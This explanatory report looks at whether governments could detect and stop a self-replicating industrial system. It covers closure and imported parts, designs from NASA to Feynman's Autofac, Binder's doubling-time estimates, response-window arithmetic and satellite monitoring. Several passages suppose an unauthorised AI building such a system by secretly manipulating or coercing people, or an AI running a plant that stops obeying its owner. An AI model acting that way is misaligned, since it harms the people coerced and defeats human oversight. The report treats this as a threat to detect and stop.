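# Whether governments could detect and stop a self-replicating industrial system

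## What is a self-replicating industrial system?

A self-replicating industrial system is a set of machines and industrial plants that can together produce more of the same with little or no human labour. It would include mines, refineries, parts factories, power stations and the robots that tend them. Nobody has built one. The world economy already produces its own machines and factories, but it depends on the labour of billions of people. Most designs for a self-replicating system also try to fit the whole production cycle onto a single site.

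Governments have reason to care about such a system because it grows by doubling. Unlike a car factory, which makes about the same number of cars each year, a factory that builds more factories adds more each year than the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says a doubling time of months is possible, even for robots that pay for their own replication. If the doubling went on long enough, whoever controlled the system would own more industry than most countries and could use it to make weapons. Whether a government could still stop it would depend a good deal on what the system needed from outside.

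### Closure and imported parts

A hypothetical plant weighs 1,000 tonnes and can make 95% of its own mass. It digs ore, smelts steel, casts frames, winds motors and builds a second plant like itself. It cannot make computer chips or precision bearings, so somebody has to buy 50 tonnes of these *imported parts* for each new plant. The first plant is the *seed*, the initial set of machines from which the system grows. Its *closure*, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can produce, is 95%. If the plant takes a year to build its copy, the *doubling time* (the time the system takes to double its productive capacity) is one year.

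The missing 5% limits how fast the system can grow. Ten doublings would turn one plant into 1,024, and the last doubling alone would require 25,600 tonnes of chips and bearings. If suppliers will sell only 50 tonnes a year, the system gains one plant a year whatever its size and has 11 plants after ten years. With no deliveries, it gains none, and the existing plants run down as their bearings wear out.

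Counting closure by mass makes a system look more independent than it is, because the parts that are hardest to make are often light. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on settlements in space, sets a separate growth condition for each class of component, so extra steel can't make up for a shortage of electronics, cells or actuators (the motors that move a robot's joints). A plant with 99% closure can be just as unable to grow as one with 90% if both lack the same chip. A *chokepoint* is a product or service with so few suppliers that controlling them controls its use. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, and a builder that runs its robots with AI needs many of them. Such computing capacity is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip; 10,000 of these chips draw about 10 megawatts.

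*Self-sustaining scale* is the size and closure at which the system can maintain and expand itself without outside supplies or human labour. Size matters as well as closure because some processes do not shrink well. A small batch of molten steel loses heat too fast, and nobody knows how to build a very small chip factory. Once a system reaches this scale, an embargo on parts no longer stops it.

### Designs on paper

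The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machine reproduction, according to NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). In his best-known model, a machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts. Following instructions on a memory tape, it picks up parts one at a time, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate. Then it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. The logic works, but the parts are supplied ready-made, so the model leaves out the problem of closure.

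A 1980 NASA summer study designed a factory that would grow on the Moon from a 100-ton seed, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Mining robots would strip the soil around the site, and paving robots would melt it into basalt slabs for a floor. The floor would hold a chemical works to extract the elements, a fabrication shop to make parts and an assembly shop to turn them into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would draw about 1.7 megawatts and produce its own weight in new machinery each working year. The growth formula is *T* = 1 + log₂*N*, where *T* is the number of working years since landing, *N* is the number of seed-sized units, and the extra year is the time the seed needs to unpack itself. After ten working years there would be 512 units. NASA's growth table allows two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered plant stands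 idle through the lunar night, so the number of units would double every two calendar years. The team called its figures crude estimates. It had also picked the one-year replication time as a trial value, then worked out what machinery would be needed to meet it.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the study, divided closure into matter, energy and information, meaning that the factory has to handle every material it is made of, generate its own power and direct its own work. They also asked whether the list of necessary machines ever ends, since each machine added to fill a gap may need further machines to make it. Suppose each machine on the list requires, on average, *m* new ones. If *m* is 1 or more, the list grows for ever. If *m* is less than 1, the additions form a geometric series, and the length of the final list is the original length divided by (1 − *m*). The list becomes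 twice as long for *m* = 0.5 and ten times as long for *m* = 0.9. Full closure is therefore possible in principle, but Freitas and Zachary could not give the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

The lunar factory study calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each ton of new machinery. More than 90% closure required between 2 and 14 tons. Full closure required 45 tons for a factory built from only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 tons for one built from the 84 elements that American industry uses. For most purposes, the study recommended stopping at 90–95% and shipping the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", its name for light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics and ball bearings. On Earth, too, a builder with willing suppliers saves a great deal by continuing to import such parts, and only a builder that expects to lose its suppliers has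 much reason to make the last few per cent itself.

A later lunar plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), also starts with a system that cannot fully copy itself. It begins with as little as 12 tonnes of remotely operated equipment and works up to full closure over about 20 years.

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a version for Earth, a colony of machines in a desert that would run on sunlight, dirt and air. Small robots called auxons would move on electrified ceramic tracks. Some would scrape up topsoil, others would carry it to ovens, and others would shape the metals and silicon that came out into solar panels, track and more auxons. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, say the robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres in size and the colony would double every three to six months. The journalist Thomas Bass, in *Robot,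 Build Thyself*, described a colony that starts at the size of a football field, doubles every six months and could cover the continent in ten years. Bass's figures are slightly inconsistent, because growing from a football field to the size of North America takes about 32 doublings, and fitting those into ten years requires one every four months or less.

Accounts of the colony's closure differ too. Bass reported that the two men had outlined a system that could copy itself with no outside material. Freitas and Merkle found that the chemistry closes, since ten common elements supply every chemical the ovens need. But Lackner and Wendt never listed what the auxons themselves are made of, or what the furnaces, sensors and chip-making plant would require, and these are the items most likely to be imported. The two physicists drew no blueprints and were only trying to show that nothing made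 the idea impossible. They also considered how to stop the colony. A radio signal would shut down the solar panels, and most of the colony would collapse without power.

In 2024 the engineer Carl Feynman proposed a much smaller system and was more open about what it would import. His "Autofac" is a metal box of about one cubic metre, weighing 50 kilograms and packed with robot arms and miniature machine tools. Most of the AI that controls it runs in a data centre elsewhere. The box takes in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and builds another box next to itself. Feynman estimated that a human machinist would need about a year to build a copy of a machine shop. Using tools at one-fifth scale cuts that time by a factor of five, and working around the clock cuts it by another factor of four. The robots' clumsiness then doubles it, which leaves about five weeks.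 By weight the inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. That last 2%, about a kilogram per box, contains nearly everything that is hard to make. Even the steel has to come from an outside mill until there are enough boxes to build and supply one.

| Design | Seed | Doubling time | What it would still import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tons | 1 working year (2 calendar years) | In the cheaper version, 5–10% by mass, such as chips and bearings |
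| Desert colony, 1995 | About a football field of panels and robots | 3–6 months | Nothing by intention; full closure never demonstrated |
| Machine shop, 2024 | 50 kilograms | About 5 weeks | Steel at first, electronics and small parts throughout |

The doubling times get shorter down the table, but they measure different things. The five-week figure is the time to machine and assemble a box from castings and bought electronics, while the lunar figure includes the time to mine the ore.

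### How far automation has come

Machinery for parts of such a system is now common. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Some plants run with almost nobody inside. Xiaomi told reporters that its phone factory in Changping, Beijing, has no human production workers on the shop floor, and *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026) gives its top speed as one phone a second. The automation there covers the steps from assembly to packaging, and the factory makes phones rather than its own machinery.

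*探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026) describes two plants that are more relevant, both visited by reporters from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. One is a "dark factory" in Shenyang where large machining centres, fed by driverless carts, work through the night cutting parts for machine tools, the equipment other factories are built from. The other is an ore-processing plant of the steelmaker Ansteel, where robots inspect and clean the mills and the staff run everything from a control room two kilometres away. So mining, refining and toolmaking are all being done with few people on site, but by different companies in different places.

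Robots also help to make robots. Freitas and Zachary described a plant that the Japanese firm Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would build other robots under about 100 supervisors. The newest example is UBTECH's humanoid robot factory in Liuzhou, southern China, which opened on 12 September 2026. UBTECH plans to build 10,000 robots a year there and says the line can produce one every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one human shift a day for a year. According to Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, UBTECH's own robots unload, stack and carry components, while final assembly relies on robotic arms, driverless vehicles and power-assisted lifting gear.

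People still work at the Liuzhou plant. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) points out that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own. The plant also depends heavily on its suppliers. In Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*, company representatives say the pace would be impossible without Chinese subcontractors, and a vice-president credits local mass production of gearboxes, actuators and sensors. "Robots building robots" fairly describes some steps in the hall, but the site's closure is low.

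In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) show that robot production amplifies itself only if 𝒫 = (*r*/*δ*) · exp(*Ka*) is greater than 1. Here *r* is the rate at which each working robot adds new robots, *δ* is the rate at which robots wear out or retire, and the exponential describes how productivity changes as the stock of robots, *a*, grows. While robots are few, the exponential is close to 1, so each robot must add more than one successor before it wears out. Zaccone and colleagues attribute the roughly 10,000 humanoids of 2025 to industry that people organised, and they know of no production data from which to estimate *r*.

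The work that remains for people is varied and hard to combine. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists installation, remote supervision, cleaning, repair, data labelling, software updates and intervening when a machine cannot handle a situation. Few of these tasks take many hours in a well-run plant, but a system that runs without people has to do all of them.

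### When could the last people leave?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, power plants and the industry that makes all of these, such that the AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is the most demanding form of self-replicating industrial system, because it must make its own chips and use no human labour. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Her definition depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI could do, so an AI able to run a power station does not count if people still run the power stations. She expects the gap between what AI could do and what companies have installed to close quickly, since AI and chip companies would race to automate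 their own production.

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives a median estimate of 50 years until AI doesn't need humans. He sees less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years, and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra agree on much but differ on how long the physical work will take.

His first reason is that he does not believe current robots come near the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and fine control over force. Cotra suspects that weak AI has held humanoid robots back more than weak bodies have, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better models would make the existing bodies useful, but she concedes that she would want to know more about the hardware.

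Lee also worries about repairing the robots. A human body lasts decades and heals its own cuts, so a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is no substitute for it. He has followed Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well six years earlier but still are not everywhere, and he suspects that reliability, upkeep and thin margins explain much of this. Once a humanoid prototype has all the needed abilities, he estimates it will take another 10 to 20 years to reach hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable units.

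Another possible obstacle is tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have and manuals leave out. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

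The Liuzhou plant offers some support for both Cotra's view and Lee's. Output of humanoid robots is climbing, which both named as a sign of shorter timelines, but the division of labour inside the plant looks like what Lee predicted, with specialised machines doing most of a job and people doing the rest. Neither has the evidence to settle the question. Cotra wants a map of the whole supply chain behind AI, from mines to chip plants, with a count of the people it still needs.

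Cotra's weaker milestones may matter more to governments than the full one, as she says herself. She asks about an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain by wearing head cameras and following instructions through earpieces. Lee accepts that a milestone like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the leftover tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs someone for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra guesses that tens of millions are needed today, but argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few willing or coerced helpers would be enough. A system that needs 500 people has not reached self-sustaining scale, but it may be very hard to stop by waiting for its workers to quit.

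### Who might build one, and who would be watching

Four kinds of builder could start such a project, and each would put governments in a very different position. A licensed company is the easiest to picture, with permits, a grid connection and something to sell. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes technological self-replication from financial self-sustenance, in which the machines earn enough to pay for their own upkeep and improvement. A company's machines can support themselves financially without making all their own parts, because the company can buy chips and bearings as long as its products sell. Its government will know where the plant is, but may not notice when the plant stops needing its suppliers.

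A state can build a self-replicating industrial system openly and with public money. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's current five-year plan puts robotics at the centre of its industry, and that its manufacturers already run about 2 million industrial robots. This is not a self-replicating system, but a state project could grow from this sort of base. The state's own government would already know about the project. Other governments would have to tell it apart from ordinary industrial policy, in a country where they cannot send inspectors.

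A secret human group has no permits or state backing. If the government of the host country notices the group, it can search the site, arrest people and cut off the electricity. A foreign government that notices first has to persuade the host government to act, or act on the host country's territory itself.

An AI system acting without authority might use any of these as cover. Cotra points out that an AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. The people ordering parts might not know whom they were working for. If the sites were in several countries, each government would have police powers only over those in its own territory.

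Four more terms help measure these differences. The *detection threshold* is the smallest size at which a given monitoring method can distinguish the project from ordinary activity. The *detection lag* is the time from the start of construction until a government recognizes what is being built. The *stopping limit* is the largest size at which a given government could still halt the project. The *response window* is the time from that recognition until the project passes the stopping limit.

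If a project starts with the 1,000-tonne plant described earlier, doubles its number of plants every year, and keeps receiving supplies, it will have eight plants after three years. Suppose that is the detection threshold. If analysts need another year to work out what the project is, the detection lag is four years, and there are 16 plants by then. The host government, with its police and its control of the grid, might be able to halt as many as 64 plants. That gives it a response window of two years, until the project reaches 64. A foreign government that could halt only 16 has no response window, even if it recognised the project on the same day.

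The builder can also change partway through a project. If the AI that runs a licensed plant stops obeying the company that owns it, the project becomes unauthorised, even though its permits are still in order.

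## How fast could it grow, and how much time would that leave?

Designs for self-replicating systems have doubling times from five weeks to two years, but those figures rest on trial values or leave out slow steps such as mining. Statistics on existing industry give a firmer starting point. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses these statistics to calculate how fast America's factories, mines and power stations could reproduce themselves if robots and AI did all the work. It finds that such an economy could double in about a year with no new technology beyond the automation itself.

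### The fastest rate at which an economy can copy itself

Binder's main data are input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. One entry might show how many dollars of steel go into each dollar's worth of cars. The latest detailed tables describe 2017 and cover about 400 industries. Binder combined them with figures on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly these wear out.

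To see how the calculation works, suppose an economy has a single industry that needs 75 cents' worth of machines and buildings for every dollar of goods it produces in a year. It spends 50 cents of each dollar on materials and energy and 5 cents on replacing worn-out equipment. The other 45 cents can go into new machines and buildings, so capacity can grow at a rate of 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 per year. Because the new machines start producing at once, growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, or about 1.2 years.

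With 400 industries, each of these numbers becomes a table. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output. *A* gives the materials and energy needed per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *B* the machines and buildings. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The left side of the equation is everything the economy makes. On the right side, some of that output goes into making other goods, some replaces old equipment, and the rest becomes new capacity. Only one mix of industries solves the equation with every output above zero. The growth rate *g* for that mix is the fastest the economy can sustain. It is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who also imagined the machine in a sea of parts.

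In an economy growing at this rate, construction would rise from about 5% of output today to nearly 20%, and machinery from about 1% to 17%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

The growth rate also depends on how many hours a week the factories run. At the hours American plants keep now, and with free labour, Binder gets a rate of 0.61 per year. Staffing every plant around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance and tool changes, raises it to 0.85. If the machines never stopped, it would be 1.38. He expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between 0.85 and 1.38.

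### Robots, ore and building time

Labour would not be free, because somebody has to build the robots and computers that replace it. In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000. A robot that works nearly all the time does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The whole system takes much longer to double, because each new robot also needs a factory, tools, steel and electricity. Including the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79 per year. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, a doubling every 18 months.

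Mines have to dig more rock for each ton of metal as they use up the best deposits, but this matters little because iron, the metal the economy needs most, is plentiful. Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that the remaining supply could support at most about twice today's stock of machines and buildings. Doubling the equipment needed for mining and fuel extraction, as a rough allowance for both problems, lowers the rate to 0.70.

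Construction lags also slow growth, because a half-built factory produces nothing. In an economy that doubles every year, a year's delay means missing one doubling. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout the work, so on average they sit unused for about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, which gives a rate of 0.59.

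The last step allows for people who want to consume some of the output. Binder illustrates this with a standard economic model of saving, which gives 0.32.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year (round-the-clock staffing) | Doubling time | Doubling time if plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 7 months |
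| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 7 months |
| Plus construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus consumption | 0.32 | 26 months | 15 months |

The consumption row is the least certain, since it depends on what the owners want. In a shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He expects rival countries and companies to reinvest more than half, for fear of falling behind.

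All these rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too few machine-tool makers and too many shops and offices, and converting its economy would take several years. Electricity generation is among the slowest parts to expand. Binder expects it to double in about four years and again in another two.

A much smaller project would reach the same size several years later. In a simplified model, Binder supposes that investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the rest of the economy after about five years if they invest 13% of national income a year, and after about twelve if they invest 0.1%. The second budget is 130 times smaller, but about seven doublings make up the difference.

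Growth could also be faster than the table suggests, because today's factories are designed for human workers and cheap borrowing. Binder calculated growth without the offices and drivers' cabs that robots would not need, with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and with older methods that use more labour and less machinery. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers needs less capital per ton of steel than a modern one with five. Together these changes cut the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months. This range is less reliable than the one-year figure, because an AI model estimated how much cheaper each type of equipment could be made, and no measurements support those estimates.

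### A second estimate, and the possibility of acceleration

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using two rougher methods. In one, they compare American manufacturing's annual output with the capital it uses. The ratio is about one to two, which implies a doubling time of two years. They then shorten this to a year or less, arguing that automated factories can run day and night and that AI would manage them better.

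Davidson and Hadshar's other method compares a robot's price with the value of its work. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. But that price is based on using existing factories, and a robot population that doubles every few months would soon need new ones. They raise the estimate to one or two years for this reason, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Elsewhere in the note, they give the initial doubling time as "a few years". Their agreement with Binder is also not fully independent, since they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

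Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. Most manufactured goods get cheaper as producers gain experience, and a robot that costs half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Judging from other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. They think the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or days, because rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts these examples as proof that physical things can double that fast, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build. It prefers engineering studies such as Binder's later design for a minimal solar power system, which could double in weeks if robot labour were abundant. That limit applies only to energy supply, and chips or machinery might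 slow the whole system down.

### What robot factories are doing now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that annual output was doubling every six months. They doubt that this pace means much, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output doubles every ten months for four-legged robots, which already do inspection and security work, and about every eight years for industrial arms. Alexander (2026), in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*, describes Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, as still in early production in November 2026.

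Precision reducers are the part most likely to limit humanoid production. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The basic humanoid that Denain and Rivière use for their estimates needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. The supply of either type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought these reducers. At the current pace, humanoid output would reach that limit after five doublings, or about two and a half years from 2025.

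The ceiling can rise because making reducers does not require the cleanrooms or extreme precision of chipmaking. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Wartime records suggest that mature types of robot could reach doubling times of 10 to 16 months under similar pressure.

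Those rates are close to Binder's, but Denain and Rivière assume human managers and workers, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. Their figures also count finished robots, while most of the growth in Binder's economy has to come from steel, machinery and buildings. Robot output may double just because assemblers bought twice as many gearboxes from suppliers.

### Chips, energy and the jobs that robots cannot do

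Several objections to a one-year doubling concern particular industries, most obviously chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that chip production probably has the longest delay of any part of the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied to a reader that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could make up for slow chip factories by building more of them. He conceded that he had not studied the question in detail and that a larger category in his data might hide the problem. His answer is reasonable for a country that already has a chip industry, but a builder without one has no chip factories to multiply.

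Energy lowers the calculated growth rate more than metals do. Binder finds that replacing the whole grid with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at the costs projected for 2030, would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45. Nuclear power would cut it to 0.50. Neither figure includes construction lags. Binder accepts that an economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. Four hours of storage will not power a factory through the night, so a system running only on sunlight would need more batteries or long idle periods, and would grow even more slowly.

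The assumption that robots can do every job is harder to defend. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe unautomated tasks as "weak links" that hold back everything around them. They calculate that if the American private business sector had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines it already used, it would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) up to 2023.

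Binder replies that automating all but a few tasks would only delay the point at which labour limits growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers released from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. A whole country can do this because it has millions of workers to move, but a secret group cannot. If the group's first site needed 50 people and the number grew in proportion to the project, it would need about 51,000 people after ten doublings.

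Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. This does not quite contradict Binder, who counts from the point when automation is complete and measures physical goods rather than GDP. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but say very little about how likely it is. That seems right. The one-year figure is useful for planning, but it is not a forecast that anyone will build such a system.

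### Why a seed would not grow like a country

Binder's rate applies to an economy that makes everything it uses, with all 400 or so industries in the right proportions and each large enough to work efficiently. It does not apply to a single isolated seed. A seed worth $1 billion would have an average of only $2.5 million for each industry. That would not buy a steel mill, let alone a chip factory, so the seed would have to leave most industries out and import what they make.

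With willing suppliers, a seed like this might double in much less than a year, as Feynman's machine shop would, because other people's factories would do the slow work. The doubling time of a system with low closure therefore depends on what it can buy, and national statistics are a poor guide to it.

The four kinds of builder would face different limits. A state with a large industrial base comes closest to Binder's model, since it can order mines, steelworks and chip plants to expand together. A licensed company would grow as fast as its orders, finance and suppliers allowed. A secret human group would have to spread out its purchases and limit its workforce, so it would probably grow more slowly and less regularly. An unauthorised AI system would also have trouble buying parts in secret, but might need fewer people. If the AI took over a state's or a company's project, it would start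 at the growth rate that project had already reached.

### Calculating the response window

A project that doubles at a steady rate takes the same time to go from 10 megawatts to 20 as from 5,000 to 10,000. So the time it needs to grow from one size to another is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in between. Let *T* be the doubling time, *V* the size at which monitoring first picks up the construction, and *L* the stopping limit. Then

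time from first visibility to the stopping limit = *T* × log₂(*L*/*V*)

The response window is the time left after analysts have recognised what they are seeing. To stop the project, the government has to decide what to do and carry it out within that window.

Suppose monitoring first detects a project when it draws 10 megawatts, and the government can no longer stop it once it draws 10 gigawatts. The project would have to grow 1,000-fold between those points, which takes about ten doublings. Both sizes are only illustrations. The first is a rough guess at what satellites might notice, and the second is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The table also assumes a three-year delay, with one year each to recognise the project, decide and act.

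| Doubling time | Growth from 10 MW to 10 GW | Response window, after 1 year to recognise | Time to spare, after 2 more years to decide and act | Size after 3 years of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 29 years | 27 years | 20 MW |
| 1 year | 10 years | 9 years | 7 years | 80 MW |
| 6 months | 5 years | 4 years | 2 years | 640 MW |
| 1 month | 10 months | None | None | Past 10 GW |

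A slow government has time to spare if the doubling time is a year or more, but if it is one month, the project passes the stopping limit before anyone has recognised it. The break-even doubling time is about 3.6 months, because ten doublings then take three years, as long as a slow government needs to stop the project. Binder's estimate of a 14-month doubling time leaves almost nine years to spare, but his fastest figure for improved production methods, a four-month doubling time, leaves only about four months.

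The doubling time matters most because the growth period is proportional to it, but depends only on the logarithm of the size at which monitoring finds the project and the largest size the government could stop. If a project doubles every year, finding it at 1 megawatt instead of 10 would give the government 3.3 more years. Being able to stop a project ten times larger would also add 3.3 years, while deciding a year sooner would save one year. If the doubling time fell from a year to six months, the growth period would shrink from ten years to five. To get those five years back, monitoring would have to find the project at about 10 kilowatts, the power used by a few houses.

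Better monitoring helps much less when growth is very fast. Detecting a project at a tenth of the size gains 3.3 years if it doubles every year, but only 3.3 months if it doubles every month. A three-year decision process would still be far too slow with monthly doubling, so the government would need to decide on its response in advance. Destroying three-quarters of the project sets it back by two doublings, which is two years at the slower rate and two months at the faster one, provided that it regrows at its old rate.

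Real growth would be less regular than the formula assumes. If a project starts with a doubling time of one year and halves it after every three doublings, roughly the pace of learning in the economy as a whole, ten doublings take 5.4 years instead of ten. The same three-year delay then leaves 2.4 years. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, the fastest case that Davidson and Hadshar consider likely, all ten take about two years, so a government that needs three years to act is too late.

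A shortage of imported parts, by contrast, would slow growth. Suppose the one-year project has reached 80 megawatts when suppliers refuse to increase their deliveries, and it can add only 80 megawatts a year from then on. It would need another 124 years to reach 10 gigawatts, unless it learned to make the missing parts itself.

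## What could satellites and other remote sensors see?

The response-window table assumes that analysts first notice a project when it draws 10 megawatts. They could notice it earlier or later, depending on where the power comes from. Solar panels supplying 10 megawatts need about a square kilometre of land, which is easy to see even in free satellite images. A data centre drawing the same power can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. In either case, analysts could look at the site for years without realising what it was.

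### Signs on the ground

Before almost any large site can produce anything, its builders clear the land, cut roads and lay foundations. They then put up steel frames, roofs and walls, followed by cooling and electrical equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives this sequence for AI data centres, and a steelworks goes up in much the same order. A working site also has its own power supply or a line from the grid, gives off heat and perhaps smoke, and has vehicles coming and going.

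The other signs depend on closure. A site with higher closure needs fewer deliveries of goods such as steel and electronics, but has to dig up more raw material. Suppose the hypothetical 1,000-tonne plant processes 14 tonnes of soil for each tonne of new machinery, the upper figure for a lunar factory with a little over 90% closure. Building its first copy would leave 13,000 tonnes of waste. Piled five metres deep, that would cover about 1,600 square metres, or 16 pixels in an image where each pixel is 10 metres across. After ten doublings, the heaps would cover about 1.7 square kilometres.

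Gas emissions are a less dependable sign. Some satellites can map plumes of methane or nitrogen dioxide, but a solar-powered site burns little fuel. Parked vehicles are ambiguous too. The Federation of American Scientists considers them weak evidence of activity at a finished data centre, since they show only that staff are probably there. An almost empty car park beside a busy factory might suggest heavy automation, but ordinary companies already run highly automated plants.

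### What each kind of satellite can show

Optical satellites take photographs. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Thermal satellites measure the heat coming off surfaces.

| Type | Finest detail | How often | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | About every 5 days | Cleared land, large buildings, solar fields | Individual machines; anything under cloud |
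| Daily optical (PlanetScope) | About 5 m | Daily | Smaller solar fields, large wind turbines | Most equipment; anything under cloud |
| Detailed commercial optical | 30–50 cm | To order | Vehicles, substations, generators, cooling fans | The inside of buildings |
| Radar | 5–20 m free, under 1 m commercial | 6–12 days free, otherwise to order | Buildings and earthworks in any weather | Colour and heat |
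| Thermal | 100 m free (Landsat), 3.5 m commercial | About every 8 days for Landsat | Which parts of a site are running | What the site makes |

Price limits how much land anyone can search in detail. The Federation of American Scientists says commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, imaging a country of a million square kilometres once would cost about $15 million. It is much cheaper to search with coarse images first and then buy detailed ones of sites that look suspicious.

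Thermal images can show whether a finished site is in use. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an image of a bitcoin-mining campus in which warm chillers and transformers show which sections are working and which are idle. SatVu, the British company that released the image, proposes to monitor steel and cement works in the same way. It launched its second thermal satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, and hopes eventually to have enough satellites to revisit a site up to 20 times a day.

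Heat is much easier to detect when it comes from a small area. Bright midday sun delivers about a kilowatt per square metre, so 10 megawatts of waste heat equals the sunshine on one hectare. If all that waste heat comes from a few furnaces or chillers, a thermal satellite has a good chance of detecting it, especially at night. Spread over a square kilometre, the same heat adds only 10 watts to each square metre, about 1% of the midday sun.

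Aircraft can photograph a site in centimetre detail and from the side, but they need access to the airspace above it. Satellites can pass over another country without permission, so they are usually better for watching it.

### A solar colony from 1 to 1,000 square kilometres

A colony of machines that runs on sunlight and uses an average of 10 megawatts, counting nights and cloudy days, would need one square kilometre of solar panels if each square metre of land yields 10 watts on average. In a Sentinel-2 image with 10-metre pixels, each covering 100 square metres, the panels would fill 10,000 pixels.

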